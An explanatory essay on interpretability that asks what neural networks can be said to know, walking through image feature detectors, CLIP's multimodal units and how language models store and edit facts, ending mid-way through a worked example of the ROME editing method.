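# Perceptual Feature Detectors and Factual Knowledge: What Neural Networks Can Be Said to Know

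## What does it mean to say that a network knows something?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the program does well on a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs or sentences with missing words. Researchers often write that a trained image network knows what a dog looks like, or that a language model (a network that predicts text) knows that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. Some also look for the part of the network that stores this knowledge. Their search is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

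"Knowledge" has no agreed technical meaning in this work, which makes it hard to say whether even a very simple network knows something. Suppose a classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into categories, sorts photographs into dogs and fish with hardly any mistakes. One could argue that it knows something about dogs and fish, because its numbers were random at first and training made them depend heavily on the photographs. If every dog in the photographs had had three eyes, the numbers would presumably have come out different, so one might even say the classifier knows that dogs have two.

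One can object that knowing about a thing involves being able to predict things about it. On that view, knowledge belongs in a generative model, a network that can produce new examples of the kind it learned from. Given the label "fish", such a model puts fins in one place and scales in another. If someone blots out half of a dog's face, the model fills in the missing half, probably with an eye in it. It can add information that was absent from the input only because its structure reflects how dogs and fish are put together. The classifier only assigns one of two labels to a photograph.

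Probability theory makes the difference fairly exact. Write *x* for a photograph. A generative model estimates p(x | dog), the probability of each possible photograph given that it shows a dog, and likewise p(x | fish). The classifier has to get only the reverse probabilities right, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(dog | x) / p(fish | x) = [p(x | dog) / p(x | fish)] × [p(dog) / p(fish)]

The classifier's answer can be computed from the generative quantities, but they cannot be recovered from the answer, because the answer depends only on a ratio, and anything equally likely in both kinds of photograph cancels out. For example, dogs and fish both have two eyes, so that fact does not help tell them apart. It might help that people tend to photograph fish from the side, with one eye showing, and dogs from the front. A classifier that used this difference would have learned something about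 photographs, and it is a stretch to call that knowing that dogs have two eyes.

The classifier's defender can correctly reply that a network that gets the ratio right has captured some of what a generative model would contain, because the ratio consists of generative quantities. The network's numbers also carry mutual information with the training photographs, meaning that someone who learned the numbers would be less uncertain about what the photographs were like. But carrying information is a weak condition for knowledge. A folder containing the same photographs carries more information about them than the classifier does, and nobody credits the folder with knowing anything. Flint (2021) discusses the general difficulty in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, part of a series on the accumulation of knowledge that also includes *Knowledge is not just map/territory resemblance*.

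So the classifier looks more like a borderline case of knowing than a clear one, and someone who thinks it knows something can accept this without changing their view of how training works. The disagreement is partly about the word "know" and partly about what the network can do. Looking at how such a network is built helps with the second part.

### Inside the classifier, and inside a language model

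Suppose the classifier is tiny and takes grayscale photographs of 28 by 28 pixels. Its input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These numbers go to a row of 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total.

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

A common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The 100 results then feed two output neurons, one for "dog" and one for "fish", and the larger output decides the label. Each row of neurons is a layer. Image networks used in practice have many layers and millions of weights, but the arithmetic is much the same.

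The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This one has 78,702 of them: 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases for the middle layer, then 200 weights and 2 biases for the output. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every photograph and remain when the network is idle. The activations are the values *a* that the neurons produce for a particular photograph. The network computes 102 new activations for each photograph, and it has none when idle.

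If a neuron's activation rises whenever there is a snout in the picture, the neuron is a feature detector for snouts. Often no single neuron corresponds to a feature we can name, so researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a set of weights, positive or negative, for adding up the activations in a layer. Suppose neuron A responds to dogs and carpets, while neuron B responds only to carpets. A dog on grass gives A = 4 and B = 0, a dog on a carpet gives A = 8 and B = 4, and a fish on a carpet gives A = 4 and B = 4. Neither neuron alone separates the dogs from the fish, but A − B is 4 for both dogs and 0 for the fish, so this direction detects dogs.

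A language model has the same components. BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes a sentence with a word blanked out and assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Given "The capital of Azerbaijan is" followed by a blank, it should ideally assign a high probability to "Baku". BERT first turns each word or word fragment into a list of several hundred numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The smaller of the two original versions has twelve layers and about 110 million parameters. Each layer mixes information between the words, so the list for the blank can take in information from "Azerbaijan", and then runs each list through a feed-forward part made of neurons like those in the classifier.

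*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a paper by Dai and colleagues that Hubinger recommends in a piece of the same name, traces facts to particular neurons in BERT's feed-forward layers. On this account, these "knowledge neurons" store the facts. Taken literally, this is slightly odd, because a neuron's activation lasts only while the model processes a sentence. Anything that persists between sentences must be in the weights leading into and out of the neuron.

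Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that training produces "a bunch of parameters that led it to do a task competently" and that we have no idea how the resulting network works. Nanda aims to find the algorithms inside the network, which goes well beyond showing that it is competent. People can easily confuse the two when they talk about what a network "knows".

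### Four claims under one word

Someone who credits the dog-and-fish classifier with knowledge of dogs might mean any of the following:

1. The network sorts dogs correctly.
2. Some internal state of the network varies with whether there is a dog in the picture.
3. The network holds that this, the thing in the present picture, is a dog.
4. The network holds that dogs have two eyes.

Sorting photographs correctly is a behavior, which we can test with photographs the network has not processed before. A high score doesn't show how the network sorts them. In *When data is messy*, the software developer Willison retells a story about an image network and the tench, a freshwater fish. When somebody looked for the pixels that counted most towards the label "tench", they found human fingers against a green background, because most of the photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. A dog-and-fish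 classifier could also score very well by relying on what surrounds the animal. We could check this by testing it on a fish in an aquarium and a puppy in somebody's hands.

The tench also complicates the claim about internal states. In anglers' photographs, a state that varies with fingers also varies with fish, since the two nearly always appear together. Whether the network has a state that varies with fish therefore depends on the pictures considered, and a claim of this sort is incomplete until someone specifies them. Such a claim can also be trivially true, because the pixels themselves already vary with dogs. Later layers cannot contain more information about the dog than the pixels did, though they can put it in a more usable form. The network also need not use a state that varies with dogs. Bau (2026), in a recorded class on interpretability, gives this as the reason for causal tracing,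 a method in which researchers corrupt an input and then restore single internal states to see which ones bring back the correct answer. Bau wants to learn which information determines the output as well as which information is present.

To say that the network holds that this is a dog is a still stronger claim, because a network that holds something can be wrong about it. Suppose a wolf activates the dog detector. If the claim is only that the detector's state varies with dogs, the wolf shows that it also varies with wolves, and the network has made no mistake. If the state is a verdict that this is a dog, the network has made an error. The right description depends on what the state is for, or on what the rest of the network does with it, and we cannot determine it from the activation alone. "Verdict" seems a fair word for the output of a classifier that was designed to label dogs, but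 it is less obviously fair for a neuron three layers down.

The remaining claim is that dogs have two eyes, and the classifier has no output that could express it. It can output "dog" or "fish", and neither label is about eyes. The network might contain a detector for pairs of eyes, but that detector would respond to the eyes in the picture it is given. It could help the network reach the label "dog" without anything in the network amounting to the general claim about dogs.

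### This dog and dogs in general

The judgment "this is a dog" is about the present input, so it is right for a photograph of a dog and wrong for a photograph of a cat. "Dogs have two eyes" states a general fact about the world. It stays true whatever photograph is shown, if any, and a terrier that has lost an eye is no counterexample. A person can easily have one kind of knowledge without the other. A small child may reliably pick out dogs but have no opinion about how many eyes dogs have in general, and someone who has only read about okapis may know several facts about them but fail to recognize one in a zoo. Philosophers draw a related distinction between know-how and knowledge-that, although they disagree about which of the two recognition is.

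In a network, the contrast roughly matches the physical difference between activations and parameters. The judgment about this photograph can only be in the activations, because the parameters were set before the photograph arrived. The parameters contribute the general ability to judge photographs. A standing fact that the network has learned must also be in the parameters, because nothing else remains when the network is idle.

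The match is only rough. If a user writes that the capital of Azerbaijan in a certain novel is Ganja, and then asks for the capital in the novel, a language model may well answer "Ganja". Its parameters have not changed, so its activations must have carried the information the user supplied. The activations must also briefly carry the fact when a model answers "Baku" from memory. Finding a fact in the activations therefore does not show that the model had it before reading the prompt.

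The distinction between recognizing something in the present input and knowing a standing fact is also different from the distinction between image networks and language models. A language model constantly recognizes things about its present input: that the text is in French, that a review is hostile, that "bank" here refers to a river. An image generator that reliably paints two eyes on a dog has at least some connection to the standing fact that dogs have two eyes, which was the point of the objection about prediction. Comparing an image classifier with a language model changes both the kind of input and the kind of knowledge, so it is easy to attribute a difference to the wrong one.

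The meaning of "know" matters in practice because researchers propose to edit what models know, to remove it and to read it out, and each proposal changes with the meaning of the word. Suppose an engineer edits a language model so that it gives a different city as the capital of Azerbaijan. The engineer can check the edit by rewording the question, asking about things that depend on the answer, and making sure that the model still gives Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia. Now suppose the engineer offers to edit the dog-and-fish classifier so that it believes dogs have three eyes. The edited classifier might accept pictures of three-eyed dogs, or reject pictures of two-eyed ones. Either result would show that its sorting had changed, but it is hard to see what further test would show that it had acquired a new belief about dogs.

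A company may want a filter that recognizes instructions for making a nerve agent, but would much prefer that the filter not contain those instructions. A report that someone has "removed the model's knowledge of nerve agents" could mean that the model lost the ability to recognize the instructions or that it lost the instructions themselves. A model that no longer reacts to the agent's name might still supply a step of the synthesis when a question describes the substance another way.

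When researchers read information out of a network, they risk mistaking a topic for a fact. A direction whose activation rises whenever a text concerns Baku indicates what the text is about, but not whether the model represents Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan or of Georgia. Normally researchers could just ask the model, and its answer would be decent evidence. This doesn't work for latent knowledge, which is information that a model has and can use but does not report. In that case, researchers have to decide in advance what kind of internal state would count as knowing.

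## What does a category detector in an image network do?

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. About a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so a network that classifies dogs poorly does poorly overall. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the network's neurons and the weights between them to work out how it recognizes a dog's head. Their account lets us ask more exactly what such a network has learned about dogs, including whether it has learned that they have two eyes.

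### From edges to dog heads

In the tiny dog-and-fish classifier, each neuron in the middle layer had its own weight for every pixel. A neuron in InceptionV1 has weights for only a small window, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the picture. The neuron therefore produces a whole map of activations, which shows where in the picture its pattern occurs. Researchers usually call a neuron of this sort a unit. Its total at position *p* is

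t(p) = Σⱼ Σ_d wⱼ(d) · aⱼ(p + d) + b

where *j* runs over the units in the layer below and *d* over the positions in the window, which might be 5 by 5. As in the tiny classifier, negative totals become zero. A positive weight is excitatory, because activity at that place in the layer below raises the total, and a negative weight is inhibitory.

Units in the first layer respond to edges, where the brightness changes sharply. Units in slightly later layers respond to lines and to short, rough pieces of curve. After these, the units that Olah and colleagues call curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each curve detector responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

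A curve detector's weights show how it works. Its positive weights from rough detectors for the same orientation are arranged along a curve, so the total input is high when each point of the arc has a short piece of curve in the right orientation. At the same points, the weights from rough detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. In a made-up example, the arc has five points, the weights are +1 and −1, every active rough detector has an activation of 2, and the bias is −5. A complete arc gives 10 − 5 = 5. A fragment that covers two of the points gives 4 − 5 = −1, which the network turns into zero. An arc that bends the other way gives an even lower total, which also becomes zero.

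Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, rather than something that merely tends to accompany curves. For example, when they optimize a picture from scratch to excite one of the units, a curve appears. Drawn curves excite the unit, while straight lines and sharp corners do not. As they rotate a picture, the unit's activation fades and the unit for the next orientation becomes active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own understanding of it, and the copy behaved much like the original, which is hard to explain if their understanding was badly wrong. They concede that some rare second pattern might also excite the units.

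The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, one set of units responds to heads that face left and a mirror-image set to heads that face right. At each step the two sets inhibit each other. Units that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Finally, some units receive excitation from both sets and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

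A much simplified version shows what the inhibition adds. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head and R the evidence for a right-facing one:

left = max(0, L − R)  right = max(0, R − L)  dog head = left + right

If either L or R is 5 and the other is 0, the dog-head unit gets 5. If both are 5, it gets 0. Simple addition would have given the highest score, 10, to a jumble of features facing both ways. The real circuit is less strict, partly because information about eyes, fur and snouts also reaches the later units by more direct routes. Still, Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced separate cases at all, since a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout might have been enough. They worked out the circuit by reading the weights and left for later a test of whether editing those weights changes the behavior as predicted.

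Some units have no simple description. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. It seems to respond to several unrelated things, and not just to a resemblance between headlights and eyes, because pictures optimized to excite it contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. InceptionV1 also has a fairly pure car detector, with excitatory weights from car-window detectors at the top of its receptive field and wheel detectors at the bottom, but in the next layer the network spreads the car signal over units that mostly detect dogs.

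Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It probably lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish them by the pattern across several units, much as A − B separated dogs from carpets. A "dog" unit's response to a car is therefore not necessarily an error, since later layers may use the same unit as part of their signal for cars.

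### How well does a unit match its label?

People who name units by looking at pictures may be too generous. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a score. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, so that for "dog" they had the exact region each dog covers. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the picture, are the unit's active region M. They then compared M with the labeled region L, adding up pixels over the whole collection:

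score = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Suppose a unit's active region covers 10,000 pixels, the dogs cover 15,000, and 5,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 15,000 − 5,000 = 20,000 pixels, so the score is 0.25.

Bau and colleagues set a low bar, counting a unit as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If the active region and the dogs cover 10,000 pixels each and share 800, the score is 800 / 19,200, or just under 0.042. The unit counts as a dog detector even though 92% of its active region is not on a dog. However, a unit can also score low when it is active only on dogs. If dogs cover 5% of the pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, its score cannot exceed 0.1. The choice of threshold matters less for comparing networks, because Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds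 left the ranking of networks much the same.

The score also depends on the list of concepts. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This pattern is useful to detect but has no everyday name, and a unit that matches no concept on the list will score badly. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels that the method assigned to units in the last convolutional layer of one network, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people.

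Bau and colleagues used the score to test whether random mixtures of units would look as meaningful as single units. They took a layer of 256 units from a network trained to recognize places. The layer's activations form a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. They rotated this space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the original units. The new axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original ones, so the original units line up with human concepts far better than random mixtures do.

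However, if the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answer to every picture. The original and rotated networks therefore have the same ability to recognize things, though the original has many nameable detectors and the rotated one has few. It seems better to say that the dog unit makes this ability easier for us to find than to say that it gives the original network more knowledge about dogs, because that extra knowledge would make no difference to anything the network does.

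### Do selective units matter more?

A unit that is active for dogs and hardly anything else looks as though it must be important for recognizing dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the general idea. For each unit they took the category with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average over all the other categories, μ_rest:

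selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for dogs scores 1. They then ablated one unit at a time by setting its activation to zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing other units.

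This is consistent with InceptionV1's dog-head detectors being real. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole categories and noted that they had not measured it for features such as eyes or snouts. A unit that detects one feature perfectly can score low on their measure. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories are animals and four are vehicles, so a perfect eye detector might average 10 for each animal category and 0 for each vehicle category. For any one animal category, the average over the other nine is 50/9, or about 5.6, which gives a selectivity of only about 0.29, even though the unit responds only to eyes and the network might depend on it heavily.

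Removing one unit at a time can also mislead. If two units carry the same signal, removing either one does no harm, even if removing both would badly damage performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that an earlier study, which removed several units together, found selectivity mildly beneficial. It also points out that removing units can only show what a finished network relies on, and that the network might have performed just as well if it had never developed selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that networks do not need to learn selectivity for categories, and that in some cases learning it makes them worse.

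A dog unit may be one of several units that detect the same thing, or the network may mostly use a signal spread over many units with no obvious label.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

The dog-head detector responds to things that look fairly alike, but some units in CLIP respond to things that look very different from one another. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures from the internet and their captions. One half of the model processes the picture and the other half the text, and training adjusts both so that matching pairs get similar results. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the half that processes pictures. One of its units responds to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of the character, and a picture of the written word "spider". By contrast, a face detector in InceptionV1 responds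 to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings or text.

Neuroscientists had reported something similar in people in 2005, including a neuron in one patient that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Such units are fairly easy to find in CLIP. Goh and colleagues sorted a random sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, while another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

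In one sense, a unit of this kind is still only perceptual, since it receives only pixels and its activation concerns the present picture. But the word "spider" does not look like a spider. The two are connected because people use the word for the animal, and CLIP could learn this only because pictures on the internet are paired with captions. Unlike a curve detector's weights, the unit's weights therefore reflect something about language and culture that the network could not have learned from unlabeled pictures of spiders.

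A fact has to include how two things are related, but a single unit's activation can indicate only that they belong together. Goh and colleagues write, perhaps half in jest, that the Spider-Man unit "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker". The unit does respond to Peter Parker, but it also responds to spiders and to the films' villains, none of whom is secretly Spider-Man, so a rise in its activation doesn't indicate that someone is Spider-Man's alias.

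CLIP's unit for Donald Trump has the same limitation. More than 90% of the pictures that activate it very strongly are related to Trump, but it also responds less strongly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. A later layer could perhaps use the strength of the activation to distinguish Trump from his associates, but the activation doesn't indicate that Pence was his vice president or that Bannon was an adviser. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of these units as a visual version of a topic feature, and warn that the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them.

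CLIP's mistakes fit this modest reading. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also automated the test on a thousand ImageNet pictures. With the word "trash" added, the model classified 95.4% of them as "waste container", although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. OpenAI reports that one unit for finance responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and that adding a few dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often caused misclassifications too.

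A person who sees an apple with "iPod" written on it can report that it is an apple with a misleading label. Written words do affect people, who are slower and make more mistakes when naming the color a word is printed in if the word spells a different color. But people know that a word is different from the thing it stands for, and CLIP's answer in these tests did not reflect that difference. The same association that lets the unit recognize Spider-Man in a drawing also lets it respond to a label when the object is absent.

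CLIP can recognize some things without having a unit dedicated to them. OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit, although the model could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco and sometimes identify the neighborhood. They suspect that the information is spread across many units in some more complicated way. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that, in models that join images and text, changing the activations of category detectors can remove a concept from the caption the model writes.

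### Do the weights contain the fact that dogs have two eyes?

Olah and colleagues describe circuits as "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world", which is a fair description of the dog-head circuit. Its weights reflect the fact that a dog's neck is behind its head. They may not reflect the number of eyes a dog has in the same way.

The weights of a dog detector probably do not specify that dogs have two eyes. The circuit has separate pathways for heads that face left and right, and a dog seen from the side shows one eye, so a detector that required two would miss many dogs. A detector that does not count eyes is easy to build. Suppose it adds 2 for each eye, 3 for a snout and 2 for fur, with a bias of −5. A dog in profile gets 2, a dog facing the camera gets 4, and a dog with three eyes gets 6, the highest score of the three. To score two eyes above three, the detector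 would need something like an inhibitory weight from a unit that responds to three eyes. Ordinary photographs contain no three-eyed animals, so training on them is unlikely to produce such a weight.

*Zoom In* contains weak evidence that the dog-head unit's weights do not rule out impossible dogs. The picture that most strongly activates the unit shows a head with impossible geometry. The unit accepts several poses, and the picture may simply blend them, but such a picture would be unlikely if the weights ruled out impossible dogs. Other networks may do better. Some units in CLIP respond to how many copies of a thing are in a picture, though such a count describes only that picture.

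Another way to look for the fact is to retrain the network. Take the dog-and-fish classifier, paint a third eye on every dog in its photographs, and train it again from the same starting values. Write θ(θ₀, X) for the parameters that training produces from starting values θ₀ and photographs X, and X′ for the altered photographs. The test looks at the difference:

Δθ = θ(θ₀, X′) − θ(θ₀, X)

If Δθ is not zero, the parameters depend on how many eyes the dogs had, which was the original reason for saying the classifier knows the fact. A stronger claim is that a neat, local change in the photographs will produce a local change in the parameters, so Δθ would also show where in the network the fact is stored.

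As it stands, the test is far too easy to pass, because almost any change to the photographs changes the parameters. Training adjusts the weights by amounts that depend on the pixel values, so Δθ will not be zero if someone brightens the pictures slightly or adds a little camera noise. Nobody would say that the classifier therefore knew the exact brightness of its photographs, or that it knew they were free of this particular noise.

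A stricter test would compare the third eye with a control. One could paint a blob of the same size and contrast on each dog's shoulder, retrain again, and see whether the eye changes the parameters more, or changes different ones. A difference would show that the effect has to do with eyes rather than paint. But even a large change would not show that the original classifier used the feature. If someone brightened all the dogs but not the fish, brightness would become an excellent way to tell them apart. The retrained classifier would then rely on it, and Δθ might be large even if the original classifier had ignored brightness completely.

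The same could be true of the number of eyes, which was nearly useless for sorting the original photographs. In the altered photographs, a third eye always indicates a dog, so the retrained classifier may develop a three-eye detector even though the original did not count eyes. Δθ would then mostly measure what the new network had learned. It would be better to test the original network, without retraining it, on pictures of dogs with one, two and three eyes, though this would still test only how it sorts images.

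The proposal is partly right. If a network's parameters would have been exactly the same however many eyes the dogs in its training photographs had, the network cannot have learned from those photographs how many eyes dogs have. This kind of dependence on the data seems necessary for learning a fact from it, but far from sufficient.

A small experiment on handwritten digits tested the bolder idea about location. The network had the same shape as the tiny dog-and-fish classifier and learned to separate 1s and 7s from 6s and 8s. The experimenter recorded how much of each parameter's movement during training came from the 1s and 7s, then trained two pairs of copies further. In the first pair, one copy got only 1s and the other only 7s, and both still got 6s and 8s. In the second pair, one copy got only 6s and the other only 8s, and both still got 1s and 7s. The aim was to see whether the parameters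 that had moved most for 1s and 7s would also differ most between the copies in the first pair.

The share of earlier movement accounted for about 28% of the variation among the weights (R² = 0.28) and 17% among the biases. The figure for the weights is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them come from pixels at the blank edges of the picture, and those that lead to the same neuron move almost in step. The result appeared when each neuron applied a smooth version of the rule that turns negative totals into zero, but nothing like it appeared with a function that squeezes every total into the range from 0 to 1.

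A possible explanation is that, with the first kind of function, a neuron's incoming weights hardly change when the network trains on a picture that leaves the neuron inactive. The incoming weights of neurons that are active for 1s and 7s would then change mostly on 1s and 7s, both before and after the copies diverge. This would help predict which parameters a new batch of pictures will change, but it would not mean that those parameters store a fact about 1s. A weight can change a lot on 1s simply because its neuron responds to upright strokes.

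## How does a language model store and retrieve a fact?

Unlike the dog-and-fish classifier, a language model can produce output that expresses a general fact. For example, it can continue "The capital of Azerbaijan is" with "Baku". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object from its parameters.

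### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Attention is the part of each layer that mixes information between words. The feed-forward parts, which come after it, hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a memory, in which a key determines when to retrieve something and a value is what comes out. Write *x* for the list of numbers that represents the current word. Leaving out the biases, a feed-forward layer with *n* neurons computes

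FF(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ

Here kᵢ is the list of weights leading into neuron *i*, and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. The product x · kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, as a neuron in the tiny classifier does, and *f* again turns negative totals into zero. So f(x · kᵢ) is the neuron's activation. The model adds the layer's output to *x* and passes the sum on.

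Suppose two neurons are active after "The capital of Azerbaijan is". The first has a key that matches text about capitals. Its value adds 1 to the scores of "Baku" and "Paris" for each unit of activation, and its activation is 2, so it adds 2 to each score. The second has a key that matches text about Azerbaijan. Its value adds 1 to the scores of "Baku" and "oil" for each unit of activation, and its activation is 3, so it adds 3 to each score. In total, "Baku" gets 5, "oil" gets 3 and "Paris" gets 2.

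Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match by picking 160 at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated its neuron. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the early layers, the patterns were mostly surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while in the later layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

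The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores for the next word, then checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that followed the text that best matched the key. In the first ten layers, the two words almost never agreed. After that, agreement rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the later layers associate patterns with next words, but weaker evidence that they store facts about the world. For example, one of the clearest values gives a high score to "part", and its key matches texts such as "owing in large". That association is knowledge of English idiom. A single neuron also rarely determines the prediction. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word differed from that of every individual value.

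*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description. It compares the keys and values with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into meaningful parts. It finds that the original neurons are nearly as easy to interpret.

### Neurons for particular facts

If some of these memories hold facts, it should be possible to find the ones that hold a given fact. In 2021, Dai and colleagues tried this in BERT. For the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin) they gave the model "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and measured how much each feed-forward neuron at the blank contributed to the probability of "Dublin". Their method, integrated gradients, raises one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value *a* and adds up the effect of each small step on the probability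 P:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. Because only one neuron's activation changes, the attribution equals P at the neuron's normal activation minus P with the activation set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the attribution is 0.10. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

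A neuron might score well on one prompt because it helps with grammar or with a particular word. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored well on most versions. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter until the average for each relation was between two and five.

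Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, for example from 0.40 to about 0.28. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The comparison neurons were chosen only for being very active on the same prompts. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

The fall is partly expected, since the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. A test on new text is more informative. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences and 0.019 on sentences selected only for mentioning the subject. Activation also depended on the wording. The neurons for Ireland's capital were very active on a sentence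 that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination.

So the neurons respond to something close to the whole question, not just to Ireland. But some of them are probably neurons for capitals in general. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

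### Tracing and rewriting a fact

BERT can use the words on both sides of a blank, but GPT models process text from left to right, so the computation at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this constraint to see where in a sentence the model retrieves a fact. Most of their experiments were on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

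Their causal tracing runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and records all the activations. The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state *h* to what it was in the first run. Meng and colleagues then compare the probabilities of the correct answer:

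total effect = P(clean) − P(noisy)
indirect effect of h = P(noisy, with h restored) − P(noisy)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word or word fragment of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers seemed to be responsible for most of this recovery. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that position brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention contribution. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

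Causal tracing examines activations, but a fact that persists must be in the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They use "key" in a slightly different sense, to mean the whole list *k* of neuron activations in the layer when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The matrix *W* of outgoing weights turns this key into a value, v = Wk. Changing the fact requires a new matrix that turns the subject's key k\* into a new value v\* and leaves the values for other keys almost unchanged.

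A real key or value has more than a thousand numbers, but two each are enough to show how the edit works. Say the first number in a value favors "Seattle" and the second favors "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (1, 1). Writing a matrix as a list of its rows, let

W = [4, 0], [0, 0]

Both keys then give the value (4, 0), so the model places both landmarks in Seattle. We want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead, so v\* = (0, 4). The value has to change by v\* − Wk\* = (−4, 4).

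The obvious edit is to add this change to the first column of *W*, because the Space Needle's key has a 1 in the first position. The new matrix, [0, 0], [4, 0], turns (1, 0) into (0, 4), as intended. But it also turns (1, 1) into (0, 4), so it now gives Paris as the location of Pike Place Market too.

ROME avoids this by taking into account which keys the layer normally has to deal with:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

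The matrix *C* is the sum of kkᵀ over the known keys. For our two keys,

C = [2, 1], [1, 1]  C⁻¹ = [1, −1], [−1, 2]  C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1)

The list (1, −1) works as a selector. Its product with the Space Needle's key is 1 − 0 = 1, and its product with Pike Place Market's key is 1 − 1 = 0. Λ is therefore (−4, 4) / 1, and the edit adds [−4, 4], [4, −4] to *W*:

W_new = [0, 4], [4, −4]

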